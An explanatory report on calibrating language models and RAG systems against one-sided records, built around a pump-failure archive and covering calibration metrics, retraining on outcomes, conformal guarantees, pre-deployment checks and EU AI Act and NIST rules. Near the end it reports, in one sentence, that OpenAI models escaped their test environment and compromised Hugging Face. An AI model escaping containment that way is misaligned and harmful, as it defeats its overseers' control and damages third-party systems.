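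If the tester pools the last two rows before calculating the ECE, the pool contains 200 forecasts of 50%, half about weak claims and half about strong ones, and exactly half of these claims are true. The forecasts of 20% and 80% are also correct on average, so the pooled ECE is zero, even though half the forecasts are off by 30 percentage points. The model would pass a test that mixed favourable and unfavourable collections equally, but a customer using the maker's chatbot would only get the favourable one.

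Mean confidence differs by 30 points between the last two rows, falling from 65% to 35%. We can measure this shift without knowing which claims are true, because the share of true claims is the same in both conditions and cancels out. For the same reason, we can't tell from the shift which condition is closer to the truth. If favourable documents moved a model's mean confidence from 50% to 65% on claims that were true 65% of the time, they would have improved its calibration.

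Measuring the signed error requires enough known outcomes. With 100 uses of a pump that works 80% of the time, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. That is enough to detect the 14-point error in the archive example, but detecting a 5-point error would take several hundred uses.

### How uncertainty should change after retrieval

Averages over many questions can hide illogical changes in a model's uncertainty on individual questions. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out five constraints on how that uncertainty should change when the model receives documents.

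| Model's answer after retrieval | What the documents imply | Uncertainty compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The answer is right | Lower |
| Unchanged | The answer is wrong | Higher |
| Unchanged | Nothing, because they are unrelated | About the same |
| Changed | The old answer was wrong and the new one is right | Lower |
| Changed | The old answer was right and the new one is wrong | Higher |

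A model might answer that Manchester United play at Wembley Stadium, then be given a passage that names Old Trafford as their ground. If it still answers "Wembley", it should at least do so with lower confidence.

None of the tested methods met all five constraints, whether they estimated uncertainty from token probabilities or compared repeated answers. They generally satisfied two and violated the other three in most cases. They also tended to get worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when the prompt contained documents.

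Soudani and colleagues propose multiplying the uncertainty score by a factor that depends on whether the answer changed and whether the documents support the old and new answers. They choose its weights on a separate set of questions. The adjusted scores satisfied more of the constraints and had a higher AUROC. They call the factor a calibration function, but AUROC measures how well the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones, so the improvement doesn't show that the scores match how often the model is wrong.

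The constraints also assume that the documents are trustworthy, factually correct and free of contradictions about the question. The reports in the pump archive are all factually correct, and they don't contradict one another because each describes a different use. Suppose a model already estimates that the pump fails 6% of the time and is then given the archive. The first constraint requires its uncertainty to fall. A method that met all five constraints would therefore make the model more confident in the wrong figure.

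### Long answers

A report of several paragraphs contains many claims and usually no stated probabilities. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure whether such a report acknowledges disagreement among its sources. A language model splits the report into short claims and labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A program then calculates two scores:

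count score = claims with documents on both sides ÷ all claims

ratio score = average over all claims of [contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)]

Lower is better for both. A claim that mentions the disagreement avoids a penalty because documents on both sides then count as supporting it. For example, a document about severe allergies conflicts with "everyone should be vaccinated" but not with "most people should be vaccinated, with exceptions for some allergies."

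The labelling works well when both sides are present. On 2,293 test cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90% of the conflicts and wrongly flagged about 2% of the cases without one. The researchers then had three smaller models write reports from conflicting passages on 100 contentious topics, and around half the claims conflicted with at least one source. Detailed instructions to hedge lowered the count score of GPT-5.4 Mini from 0.513 to 0.502 but raised that of Qwen3-32B from 0.539 to 0.558. The method itself may partly explain these results, because if a model writes "one study found a benefit, but another found none", the program may split the sentence into two claims and penalise each as one-sided.

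Telling a model about the conflicts can improve its answers. On a set of two-option questions about common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 84.9% of the time with ordinary retrieval and 89.0% after it received the conflict labels and answered again. Instructions to consider the evidence carefully, without labels, raised accuracy to 86.8%, so they accounted for nearly half of the gain.

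Neither score measures calibration, because neither uses probabilities or outcomes. Both also treat all documents as equally reliable. The more serious problem for a one-sided record is that a claim with no contradicting documents gets the best possible score. If the pump's maker deleted the 50 failure reports from its archive, its chatbot's score would stay the same or improve.

### Scoring forecasts against experiments

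EDB-Bio, the biology test on which frontier models did no better than a constant forecast of 50%, has both probabilities and outcomes. Igoe and colleagues built it from 96,000 hypotheses for training and 6,000 for testing. The hypotheses cover the effects of drugs on gene activity in cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need to grow, and links between genetic variants and human traits. For each hypothesis, the researchers held back the result that tested it directly and used that result as the label. They gave the model related results, such as the same drug's effect on other cells, mixed with irrelevant ones.

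On part of the test, the model gave a new probability after each additional result, which let the researchers measure how much weight it assigned to that result. They measured this weight in decibans, defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. For example, moving from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by four, which is a weight of about 6 decibans.

To test whether such updates are the right size, Igoe and colleagues compare hypotheses that started from similar probabilities. Suppose a result raised the model's estimates by 6 decibans for some hypotheses and barely changed them for others. If 6 decibans was right, the odds of being true should be four times as high in the first group. If they are only twice as high, the result justified about 3 decibans and the model overreacted. The researchers repeat this comparison for updates of different sizes and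 fit a line relating the justified updates to the model's updates. A slope of 1 means the model's updates are the right size on average, and a slope of 0.5 means they are twice as large as they should be.

The slope was below 1 for every model. It was 0.13 for a small Qwen model answering without reasoning, which is the source of the eightfold overreaction reported earlier. The frontier models had slopes between 0.13 and 0.89, the best value. Random variation exaggerates the problem somewhat, because each stated probability was a single sample and the noise makes updates appear less justified by the outcomes.

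### A test with half its hypotheses true

The models' probabilities may have been too low overall partly because the hypotheses were split evenly between true and false. This effect could be large, since positive results were much rarer in the original data. Only about 9% of the drug measurements were significant, and cells depended on a gene in 9.7% of the gene and cell combinations.

Rebalancing selects hypotheses by whether they are true. Turning a set in which 10% of hypotheses are true into one in which 50% are true requires keeping true hypotheses at nine times the rate of false ones. Suppose a forecaster is perfectly calibrated for the original set and gives some hypotheses a 50% chance. In the rebalanced set, the odds for those hypotheses are nine times higher, so 90% of them are true. The forecaster would look 40 points too pessimistic about them without having made any mistake.

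The results for the three areas partly fit this explanation. Claude Opus 5 had a calibration error of 0.33 on drug effects and 0.31 on the genes that cancer cells need, where positive results are naturally rare. Its error was only 0.08 on genetic links to traits, which come from a catalogue with plentiful positive results. The modest gain from telling models to start from 50% suggests that this explanation is incomplete. The low probabilities therefore don't show that models are too pessimistic about ordinary research, and they don't rule out the optimism that Lee expects from models trained on published successes.

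The catalogue of genetic links is one-sided because it collects published, statistically significant findings and contains few negative ones. In this area, none of the evidence counted against a hypothesis. The labels came from the same catalogue, so they aren't outside outcomes in the sense used here. A low calibration error on them is weaker evidence about calibration than the errors in the other two areas, where the source data included many null results.

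The finding that models overreact is more secure, because the slope test compares two groups of hypotheses. If rebalancing depends only on whether a hypothesis is true, it multiplies the odds in both groups by the same factor, which cancels out in the comparison.

### Training on outcomes

Igoe and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on the outcomes and called the result Ibis0. When the model states a probability *p*, it receives a reward of

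1 − (*p* − outcome)²

with an outcome of 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it isn't. Bluffing lowers the average reward. If 80% of some group of hypotheses are true, stating 80% costs 0.16 on average and stating 100% costs 0.20. The researchers trained one version to reason before answering and one to answer immediately. A third version, a classifier, outputs a probability directly instead of writing it, and its training used log loss. The calibration error in the table is a version of ECE without bins.

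| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.752 |
| Constant forecast of 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.033 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.820 |

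After training, a small open model had a better Brier score than either frontier model, and reasoning before answering no longer helped. The version without reasoning had the best slope, 0.89, the only one whose margin of error included 1. The classifier had the best Brier score but a slope of only 0.41, so a model can forecast well overall while revising its forecasts too much along the way.

Some test results had also appeared as evidence during training, including the answers to 53% of the test cases on genetic links. Removing these cases changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so memorisation explains little of the improvement.

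When Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two areas and tested it on the third, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but essentially none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. Half the hypotheses in each area were true, and they acknowledge that this may be why calibration carried over. A model that learns to keep its forecasts centred on 50% will do better on any test with that split. In a laboratory where 10% of hypotheses are true, such forecasts would be far too optimistic.

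The trained models could also help researchers choose experiments. A program used the classifier's probabilities to calculate which experiment's result would reduce uncertainty most. Its first choice yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the best frontier model's choice, although the researchers measured information by the change in the classifier's own probabilities. An Ibis0 model that was simply asked to pick an experiment did no better than the other models.

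### Rescaling the probabilities

Developers who can't retrain a model can still adjust its probabilities afterwards. The standard method, Platt scaling, uses a straight line in log-odds:

ln(adjusted odds) = *a* × ln(model's odds) + *b*

The developer chooses the *a* and *b* that best fit a set of cases with known outcomes. Changing *a* makes all the forecasts more or less extreme, and changing *b* moves them all up or down. The order of the forecasts stays the same if *a* is positive, so the AUROC doesn't change.

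Igoe and colleagues fitted the line on half the test cases in each area and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves. This lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's Brier score from 0.288 to 0.206 and its calibration error from 0.260 to 0.024. Claude Opus 5's Brier score fell from 0.277 to 0.200. The Ibis0 classifier, rescaled in the same way, still did better, at 0.171. Most of the frontier models' disadvantage therefore came from the scale of their probabilities, and the rest from how they ranked the hypotheses. The researchers warn that the method needs representative labelled cases and may fail when conditions change.

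The labels in the pump archive aren't representative. Fitting the line to them would leave a forecast of 5.9% (−2.77 in log-odds) unchanged. It would lower a correct forecast of 20% (−1.39 in log-odds) to 5.9%, because the best fit with *a* fixed at 1 has a *b* of −1.39.

A developer who knows the filing rates can instead set *b* to the logarithm of the earlier correction factor:

*b* = ln(1 ÷ 0.25) = 1.39

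This works even for a model that gives different patients different forecasts, as long as those forecasts match the archive.

| Chance of failure learned from the archive | Log-odds | Log-odds after adding 1.39 | Corrected chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −3.89 | −2.51 | 7.5% |
| 5.9% | −2.77 | −1.39 | 20% |
| 15% | −1.73 | −0.35 | 41% |

A single value of *b* is enough only if filing depends solely on whether the pump failed. If the maker files a quarter of all failures but hardly any that involve children, the correction will be too small for children and too large for adults.

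Under the same assumption, the developer can estimate *a* from the archive, because the archive's selection distorts only *b*. The developer then needs only enough outside outcomes to estimate *b*. Suppose the hospital records 20 failures in 100 uses. The 95% interval for the true failure rate runs from about 13% to 29%, which puts the filing rate for failures between about 0.15 and 0.43. This range is wide, but it rules out the assumption that the maker filed everything.

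### Guarantees that assume a fair sample

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time, without correcting the model's probabilities. The developer takes questions with known answers and scores how poorly each right answer fits the model's prediction. For a 90% rate with 100 questions, the cut-off is the 91st-lowest score, because 90% of 101 rounds up to 91. For a new question, the set includes every answer that scores no higher than the cut-off.

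The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, but it assumes exchangeability, which means that the earlier cases and the new one are equally likely to have appeared in any order. If someone removed certain cases before the developer drew a sample, the guarantee no longer applies to the full set of cases.

In the pump archive, the pump worked in 94% of the reports, but it works for only 80% of patients. A prediction set containing only "it will work" therefore meets the 90% guarantee on held-out reports but not for patients. Counting each failure report four times would restore the true proportions. To meet the guarantee, the set would then have to include both "it will work" and "it will fail". That would be of no use to a doctor, but it wouldn't overstate the evidence.

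Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* that gaps in retrieval can also break the guarantee. Their system retrieves ten passages for each question and marks those above a cut-off as trusted. They set the cut-off so that 90% of correct passages should pass, so about 90% of questions should have at least one trusted passage. Most of the 13 question sets came reasonably close, but two sets of financial questions reached only 61.4% and 75.8%.

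For these questions, the search program often failed to put the correct passage among the ten. A passage that isn't retrieved has no score, so the researchers had set the cut-off using only the correct passages that the program found. Discarding untrusted passages made the answers worse. The share of answers that another model judged consistent with the reference fell from 65% to 50% on one financial set and from 60% to 50% on the other, though filtering raised it by up to about six points on other sets. This failure was detectable because too few questions had a trusted passage. The pump archive could lack that warning sign, since it could supply many relevant, high-scoring reports for every question and still omit most of the failures.

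A related method limits errors by letting a model decline to answer. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had models judge whether other models' answers were correct. The judge gives a verdict from memory if its uncertainty is low enough. Otherwise it searches the web and tries again, abstaining if it is still too uncertain. The researchers chose the two uncertainty thresholds using questions with known answers, so that the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate stayed below a target.

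Average error rates stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of models and question sets. Web search also let the judges answer much more often. With a target of 20%, one small judge gave verdicts on 82% of the questions in one set with search, compared with 7% from memory alone. The mathematical guarantee covers only thresholds fixed in advance, but the researchers searched many pairs of thresholds for the best one, so they also reported a more conservative version.

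Badshah and colleagues then tested whether the thresholds would still work as the web changed. About three months later, they repeated the searches for two question sets. The overlap between the old and new top three pages was 0.47 for one set and 0.40 for the other, where 1 means identical, but error rates remained below the targets. They infer that the pages had changed more than the quality of the evidence had. The test covered ordinary changes to the web, in which no one was trying to remove one side of the evidence.

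A confidence limit on the error rate does not correct for known answers that come from a one-sided record. Suppose a judge accepts the verdict "it worked" for all 850 pump reports and is wrong about 50 of them. The upper limit on its error rate is then about 7%, so a developer with a 10% target would approve the system even though it is wrong 20% of the time in the hospital.

### Giving the model alternatives

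Outside outcomes are hard to collect, so a correction that didn't need them would be useful. Psychologists have reduced overconfidence in people by asking them to consider why they might be wrong, or to think about other answers. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested a similar idea on nine language models, all now old. Each model first answered factual questions freely and stated its confidence. It then answered the same questions by choosing between the right answer and three plausible false ones, which he calls distractors.

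On SimpleQA, a set of hard questions, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037, and every other model improved too. The benefit was smaller on easier questions, and on TriviaQA the ECE rose for GPT-4o, from 0.071 to 0.083, and for GPT-4-turbo, from 0.025 to 0.048.

The method doesn't fit a correction to labels, but this version still needs an answer key because someone has to include the right answer among the options. Including it also makes the questions easier. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 8% to 47%, and its ECE fell from 0.750 to 0.320. If its calibration errors were all overconfidence, its average confidence was roughly 83% before and 79% after, so nearly all the improvement in calibration would have come from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. A version in which the model generated its own alternatives would need no answer key, but Chhikara didn't test one.

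The alternatives for the pump are easy to list because it either works or fails. A prompt that named both outcomes might lower a model's confidence from 94%, but the right level can't be calculated from the archive without the filing rate.

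## Which checks could detect the distortion before deployment?

The pump archive doesn't contain its own filing rate, but an evaluator can estimate that rate from other sources, or at least find signs of distortion, before a hospital relies on the model. The table lists six checks in the order an evaluator would run them, first on the documents and then on the model.

| Check | What the evaluator needs | Would it reveal the missing failures in the pump archive? |
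|---|---|---|
| Count the record against an outside register | The record, and a list of events that someone else keeps | Yes |
| Measure how much text comes from one source | The documents, or a good description of them | No, but it would show that one company wrote them all |
| Remove or add a source | The documents, and a way to rerun the model | Only if someone else has documents to add |
| Plant a known omission | The documents, and a way to rerun the model | No, but it would show how the model reacts to omissions |
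| Score forecasts on outside outcomes | The model's probabilities, and results the maker doesn't control | Yes |
| Ask in several languages or from several collections | Ordinary use of the model, and a choice of languages or collections | Only if someone else supplied some of the text |

### Counting the record against a register

The purchasing office's count of 1,000 uses put the pump's failure rate between 5% and 20%. A register that also lists outcomes is more useful, because the evaluator can look up individual events in the archive and estimate the filing rate directly. Suppose a hospital's maintenance log lists 40 pump failures, and the archive has reports of only 10 of them. The estimated filing rate for failures is 25%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 40%. If the maker files every success, the odds correction gives a true failure rate between 13% and 31%, so the evaluator can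 rule out 5.9% before querying the model.

The estimate assumes that a failure in the hospital's log is no more likely than any other failure to reach the archive. If technicians write the log entry and notify the maker at the same time, the estimated filing rate will be too high and the corrected failure rate too low. If the log lists only serious failures, the error could go in either direction, depending on whether the maker is more or less willing to file those.

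Dan and colleagues used public registers of drug trials to estimate how many results were missing, but many subjects have no such register. Nobody lists every event a newspaper could have reported, for example, so this check can't measure what a state's media leaves out. It also examines only the record, and a model may have learned about the pump from other text.

### Measuring how much comes from one source

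Without a register, an evaluator can still find out how many independent voices a collection contains. A common measure of concentration gives each publisher its share of the documents and calculates

effective number of sources = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

Suppose the pump's maker wrote 80% of a hospital's documents about the pump, and 20 other publishers wrote 1% each. The effective number of sources is 1 ÷ (0.80² + 20 × 0.01²), or about 1.6, although 21 publishers contributed.

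The evaluator should group documents by shared wording as well as by website, because copied text can spread well beyond its publisher's pages, as state-coordinated articles did in Waight and colleagues' search. The evaluator can use a high concentration of documents in one group to decide which source to examine next, though it doesn't prove that the text is slanted.

Lack of access makes it hard to check training text for one-sidedness. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) notes that the makers of models such as ChatGPT and Claude don't disclose the exact composition of their training data. Outsiders can instead measure public collections such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use. In a late-2025 release, 42.08% of the content was in English and 6.48% was in Russian, the next most common language. These figures describe the archive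 before developers filter it and add their own data.

An evaluator who has a copy of the maker's archive can also test whether a model was trained on it. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out tests for whether a developer trained on a given document, whether it trained on any of a given collection, and which parts of the collection it used. The tests control the rate of false positives if the documents meet an exchangeability assumption like the one used in conformal prediction. The researchers tried the framework on books and scientific papers from pretraining, and on synthetic text and medical questions from fine-tuning.

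A positive result would show that the model was exposed to the maker's reports, but not how much they influenced it. Tests of this kind also cannot reveal whether failures went unreported.

### Removing or adding a source

The evaluator can measure a source's influence by removing it from the collection, asking the same questions again, and comparing the answers and probabilities. This takes little compute for a RAG system because it doesn't require any training. The paired design from the previous section keeps the questions equally difficult.

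An evaluator who removes a source to test its influence also has to remove its copies. If a trade magazine and two news sites have reprinted the maker's test report, removing only the original may change nothing, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the report had no influence. Measuring duplication first helps avoid this mistake.

Adding a source can reveal more than removing one. If adding a regulator's report raises the model's estimate of the failure rate from 6% to 15%, the collection lacked information that matters to the estimate. If the estimate doesn't change, the regulator may agree with the maker, or the model may have ignored the report, as it would under Liu and colleagues' rule for conflicting passages. The evaluator can read the report to find out which.

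Removing a source from training data is much more expensive because it requires retraining the model. Waight and colleagues did a version of this by continuing the pretraining of one model on different Chinese texts. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) describes a larger comparison, in which researchers trained nine models, one for each combination of three model designs and three text collections. They cut two of the collections to 89 billion tokens, the size of the third, so that differences between models wouldn't come from the amount of text. They tested whether the models recommended too many or too few opioids for different kinds of patients, which measures the direction in which the recommendations lean. The researchers could also have tested calibration with the same models if they had recorded probabilities and known the right answers.

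Some approximate methods require less compute. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey of ways to trace a model's output to its training data, covers influence functions, which estimate how the output would change without a given document. Developers can also put recognisable markers in documents before training. Both methods can connect an answer only to documents that exist. If every available document came from the pump's maker, an evaluator who removed some of them would still have only the maker's documents.

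### Planting a known omission

An evaluator can also deliberately remove reports from an archive and check whether the model's confidence falls. The table shows what would happen if the evaluator did this to copies of the pump archive and the reader treated the remaining reports as a random sample.

| Reports removed | Reports left | Failures left | Reader's estimate of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
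| None | 850 | 50 | 5.9% |
| 25 at random | 825 | about 49 | 5.9% |
| 25 failures | 825 | 25 | 3.0% |
| 40 failures | 810 | 10 | 1.2% |

If the evaluator removes 25 failures without leaving a trace, confidence that the pump will work should rise from 94% to 97%. Even a careful reader would become more confident, because nothing in the altered copy shows that it is incomplete. The rise measures how much influence someone could gain by withholding reports, but it is not evidence of faulty reasoning.

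To test fairly whether the model notices that reports are missing, the evaluator must give it a clue. The evaluator could leave the original serial numbers on the reports, so that the missing ones leave gaps in the sequence, or tell the model that someone removed half of the failure reports. A careful reader who knows that half were removed would double the odds of failure and return to 5.9%. A model that stayed at 3.0% would make the same mistake as the participants in Enke's experiment who averaged only the numbers on the screen.

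The maker's archive is already missing 150 failures, so a test that starts from it can show how the model reacts to further omissions but not how many failures were missing at the start. A hospital's complete log of 1,000 uses would be a better starting point, because the evaluator would know the true failure rate and could recreate the archive by withholding 150 of the log's 200 failures.

Planted omissions may also differ from real ones, because an evaluator would probably remove failures at random, whereas a company might remove the most embarrassing ones. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some indirect support for artificial tests. The study changed only the name in otherwise identical texts and measured how a model's predictions changed. Bias in synthetic texts correlated strongly with bias in real ones. But the study tested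 names, so it doesn't show that artificial gaps in a record resemble natural ones.

Kim and colleagues ran a test similar to part of this check, in which they removed half of the evidence, but not from only one side. Lee's test with clinical trials would come closer, but it has only been proposed.

### Scoring forecasts on outside outcomes

If the evaluator can get outcomes from a hospital, a small number is enough to expose an error as large as the one in the pump example. The usual formula for the number of cases is

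*n* = [1.96 × √(*f* × (1 − *f*)) + 0.84 × √(*t* × (1 − *t*))]² ÷ (*t* − *f*)²

where *f* is the forecast failure rate and *t* is the true one. The 1.96 limits the chance of rejecting an accurate forecast to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of rejecting the wrong one. For a forecast of 5.9% and a true rate of 20%,

*n* = [1.96 × 0.235 + 0.84 × 0.400]² ÷ 0.141² ≈ 32

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is rough for so few cases, so its result is worth checking against exact binomial probabilities. In 32 cases, the evaluator should expect about two failures if the forecast is right and about six if the true rate is 20%. An evaluator who rejects the forecast after five or more failures would do so 3.8% of the time if the forecast were right and 79.6% of the time if the true rate were 20%. With 33 cases, these figures rise to 4.2% and 81.8%, which meets both targets.

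This rule uses the whole 5% significance level to test whether failures are more common than forecast. An evaluator who allows only 2.5% in that direction would need six failures to reject the forecast. With 32 cases, the chance of catching the error would then be only 64%, and restoring it to about 80% would take 38 cases.

Smaller errors take many more cases to detect. By the same formula, a forecast of 10% would need 86 cases, and a forecast of 15% would need 430. The cases also have to be reasonably independent. If all 32 uses involved pumps from one batch, and their outcomes had a correlation of 0.05, they would provide about as much information as 13 independent cases.

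Igoe et al. and Sehwag et al. scored models' forecasts against the results of experiments, so the general method is practical. However, some of the results they used for scoring came from selectively published findings.

A new pump may have no outcome data until doctors start using it. A hospital can then record the model's forecasts without showing them to anyone and compare them with what happens. This delays the model's deployment, but 33 uses might take only a few weeks.

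The check also doesn't show why a forecast is wrong. The archive may omit failures, the model may have misread it, or this hospital's staff may use the pump badly. To find the cause, the evaluator would have to combine the check's result with those of the earlier checks.

### If the maker chooses the cases

The calculation is useless if the pump's maker supplies the 32 cases from its archive. About 5.9% of them would be failures, so the wrong forecast would pass the check 96% of the time.

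A maker could also defeat the check by excluding a few cases. Suppose a hospital submits 33 cases with six failures, and the maker may exclude any it considers "user error". If it excludes two of the failures, only four remain, too few to reject the forecast. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance which cases to include and what counts as a failure. "The next 33 uses on this ward" is a good rule because nobody knows the outcomes when they agree to it.

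It also matters who decides which results to publish. If a developer commissions five separate tests of this size, the chance that at least one misses the error is 63%. A developer that publishes only the best result would probably have a reassuring report, and its published evaluations would themselves be one-sided. Registering each test before it begins would let outsiders see how many results are missing.

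### Asking in several languages or from several collections

An outsider with no access to the documents or outcomes can compare the model's answers to the same question in different languages. A customer of several RAG services can compare answers based on different document collections. Waight and colleagues compared answers across languages for 37 countries, and Li and colleagues compared answers based on rival governments' media. Their tests measured which way the answers leaned, but an evaluator could also record probabilities.

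When a model's estimates disagree, an evaluator can calculate a minimum error without knowing the true rate. Suppose a model estimates an average failure rate of 6% for a set of pump uses when it answers in English, and 20% for the same set when it answers in German. Because the two are 14 percentage points apart, at least one must be wrong by seven points or more, whatever the true rate is. The evaluator needs outcome data to tell which.

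Agreement between two answers is much weaker evidence than disagreement. If the maker has translated its brochure into German, both answers may come from the same document. The training text can also carry one language's influence into others. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* suggests that cultural knowledge from English texts is likely to make up an even larger share of models' output than of their training data. Two collections with different owners can also agree because they share a supplier.

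### What access an evaluator needs

An evaluator should test the system that people will use, including its document collection, search program and instructions. Testing the underlying model alone would miss the collection's effects. The evaluator also needs a probability for each answer, which can come from the model's stated confidence or its token probabilities. Getting stated confidence requires no special access, but reading token probabilities may need the developer's cooperation. Tests that remove sources or deliberately create omissions require permission to edit a copy of the collection.

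The test answers should stay out of the model's reach. Bordoloi (2026) reported in CDO Magazine that the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had launched a programme that scores AI models on blind datasets in a secure environment. The programme begins with models that interpret images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* notes that the launch followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

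Organisations can submit their own datasets to the NIST programme, which would suit a hospital that wanted to test forecasts without publishing its patients' records. But keeping the dataset secret only stops a model from learning the answers in advance. If the pump's maker submitted the dataset, it would still contain only the cases selected under the maker's filing rule.

### What the EU AI Act requires

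The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring developers of "high-risk" systems to check their data for missing cases. This legal category covers some uses of AI in employment, credit assessment and medical devices. The text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which includes amendments from July 2026, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must also examine the data for biases likely to affect health and safety, and identify gaps that would prevent them from complying.

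An archive that omits three quarters of a pump's failures would be hard to defend under that wording. However, Article 10 doesn't specify how developers should establish that their data is complete, or require them to compare it with an outside register. A company could examine its archive in good faith and find nothing wrong with any of the 850 reports.

The article also refers only to training, validation and testing data. Documents that a finished system searches while answering questions don't obviously belong to any of these, so a hospital chatbot might use the maker's archive without bringing the archive under Article 10. If the chatbot was high-risk and the developer used some of the reports to test it, those reports would count as testing data.

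None of these duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the law and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. According to the National Law Review, the first group includes employment and credit assessment, and the second includes medical devices. The original start date for the first group was 2 August 2026.

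In a version from before the July amendments, the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires developers to design high-risk systems for an appropriate level of accuracy and to declare the accuracy figures and measures in the instructions for use. Neither Article 15 nor Article 10 mentions calibration, so a developer could declare that its model was right 80% of the time without disclosing that the model's stated confidence was 94%. But Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", which could include calibration.

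Article 15 requires defences against data poisoning, in which attackers manipulate a training dataset. That wouldn't help with the pump archive, because the provision concerns outsiders who tamper with a system without authorisation, and the maker is entitled to decide what goes into its own records.

### The template for training data

A separate rule requires developers of general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude to publish a summary of their training content, using the standard form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Developers describe the data on this form but don't have to report any test of calibration. One stated aim of the form is to help companies that build on a model assess how diverse its data is. An evaluator would need the same information to measure concentration.

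The form gives only a rough picture of the training data. Developers don't have to disclose how much of it came from each source. They report the total amount of text in one of three bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They must also list the 10% of scraped web domains that supplied the most content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A medical pump maker's website would probably be too small to appear.

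The pump's maker could also give its archive to the developer directly. If the developer paid for a commercial licence, it would only have to disclose that it had licensed some data and the type of data, such as text or images. Without such a licence, it would have to name the archive if the source was publicly known and otherwise describe it in general terms.

Developers don't have to include retrieval documents in their summary of training content unless the model learns from them. The European Commission acknowledges that these documents can significantly influence a model's output, and lets developers describe them voluntarily. Its AI Office can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an inadequate summary, but doesn't check whether the developer trained on specific content.

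### What developers publish

Developers were slow to publish these summaries. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for them in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller or non-commercial developers and a similar document from Microsoft.

Enforcement began on 2 August, and the number has since risen sharply. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker that uses Blankvoort and colleagues' scoring method, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one. These are some of its grades:

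| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The grades come from up to 242 questions about how clearly and completely a developer filled in the form, so they measure documentation rather than the balance of the data. Bria 3.2, an image model, earned B+ and A+. Its developer said it had trained only on licensed data, and the form has relatively few questions about such data. A model trained entirely on one company's licensed archive could therefore get a good grade.

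In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that no developer had named the specific websites it scraped, although the form asks for them. Most developers said they had used well-known collections such as Common Crawl but didn't say which release. Without these details, an evaluator can't examine the same web pages or count how many came from one source.

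Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that nobody outside the company verifies the entries in these summaries. He adds that developers report on the form whether they used a type of source, but not how heavily they relied on it. A developer that used one licensed collection ticks the same box as one that trained almost entirely on licensed data.

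Some developers volunteer more information in their research papers. Tilde, for example, describes how it filtered its Russian text in enough detail for outsiders to design a test of the filter's effect.

### Guidance from NIST

NIST's 2024 profile of the risks of generative AI describes several of these problems, but it is voluntary guidance and doesn't require developers to test calibration. NIST warns that people may trust a false answer because the model supplies convincing reasoning or citations, and that a model's flaws can spread to every product that depends on it. The profile also adopts a definition of high-integrity information that includes acknowledging uncertainty and having a clear chain of custody. The pump archive could have a clear chain of custody, since a hospital could trace every report to the maker, and still leave out most of the failures.

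NIST's more recent work covers how to run and analyse tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on draft practices for testing language models. *New Report*, which introduces a publication on statistical models for evaluation, warns that common ways of analysing benchmark results may not quantify uncertainty accurately. Uncertainty here means the margin of error around a test score, not the confidence a model expresses in its answers. An evaluator scoring the 33 pump cases needs both.

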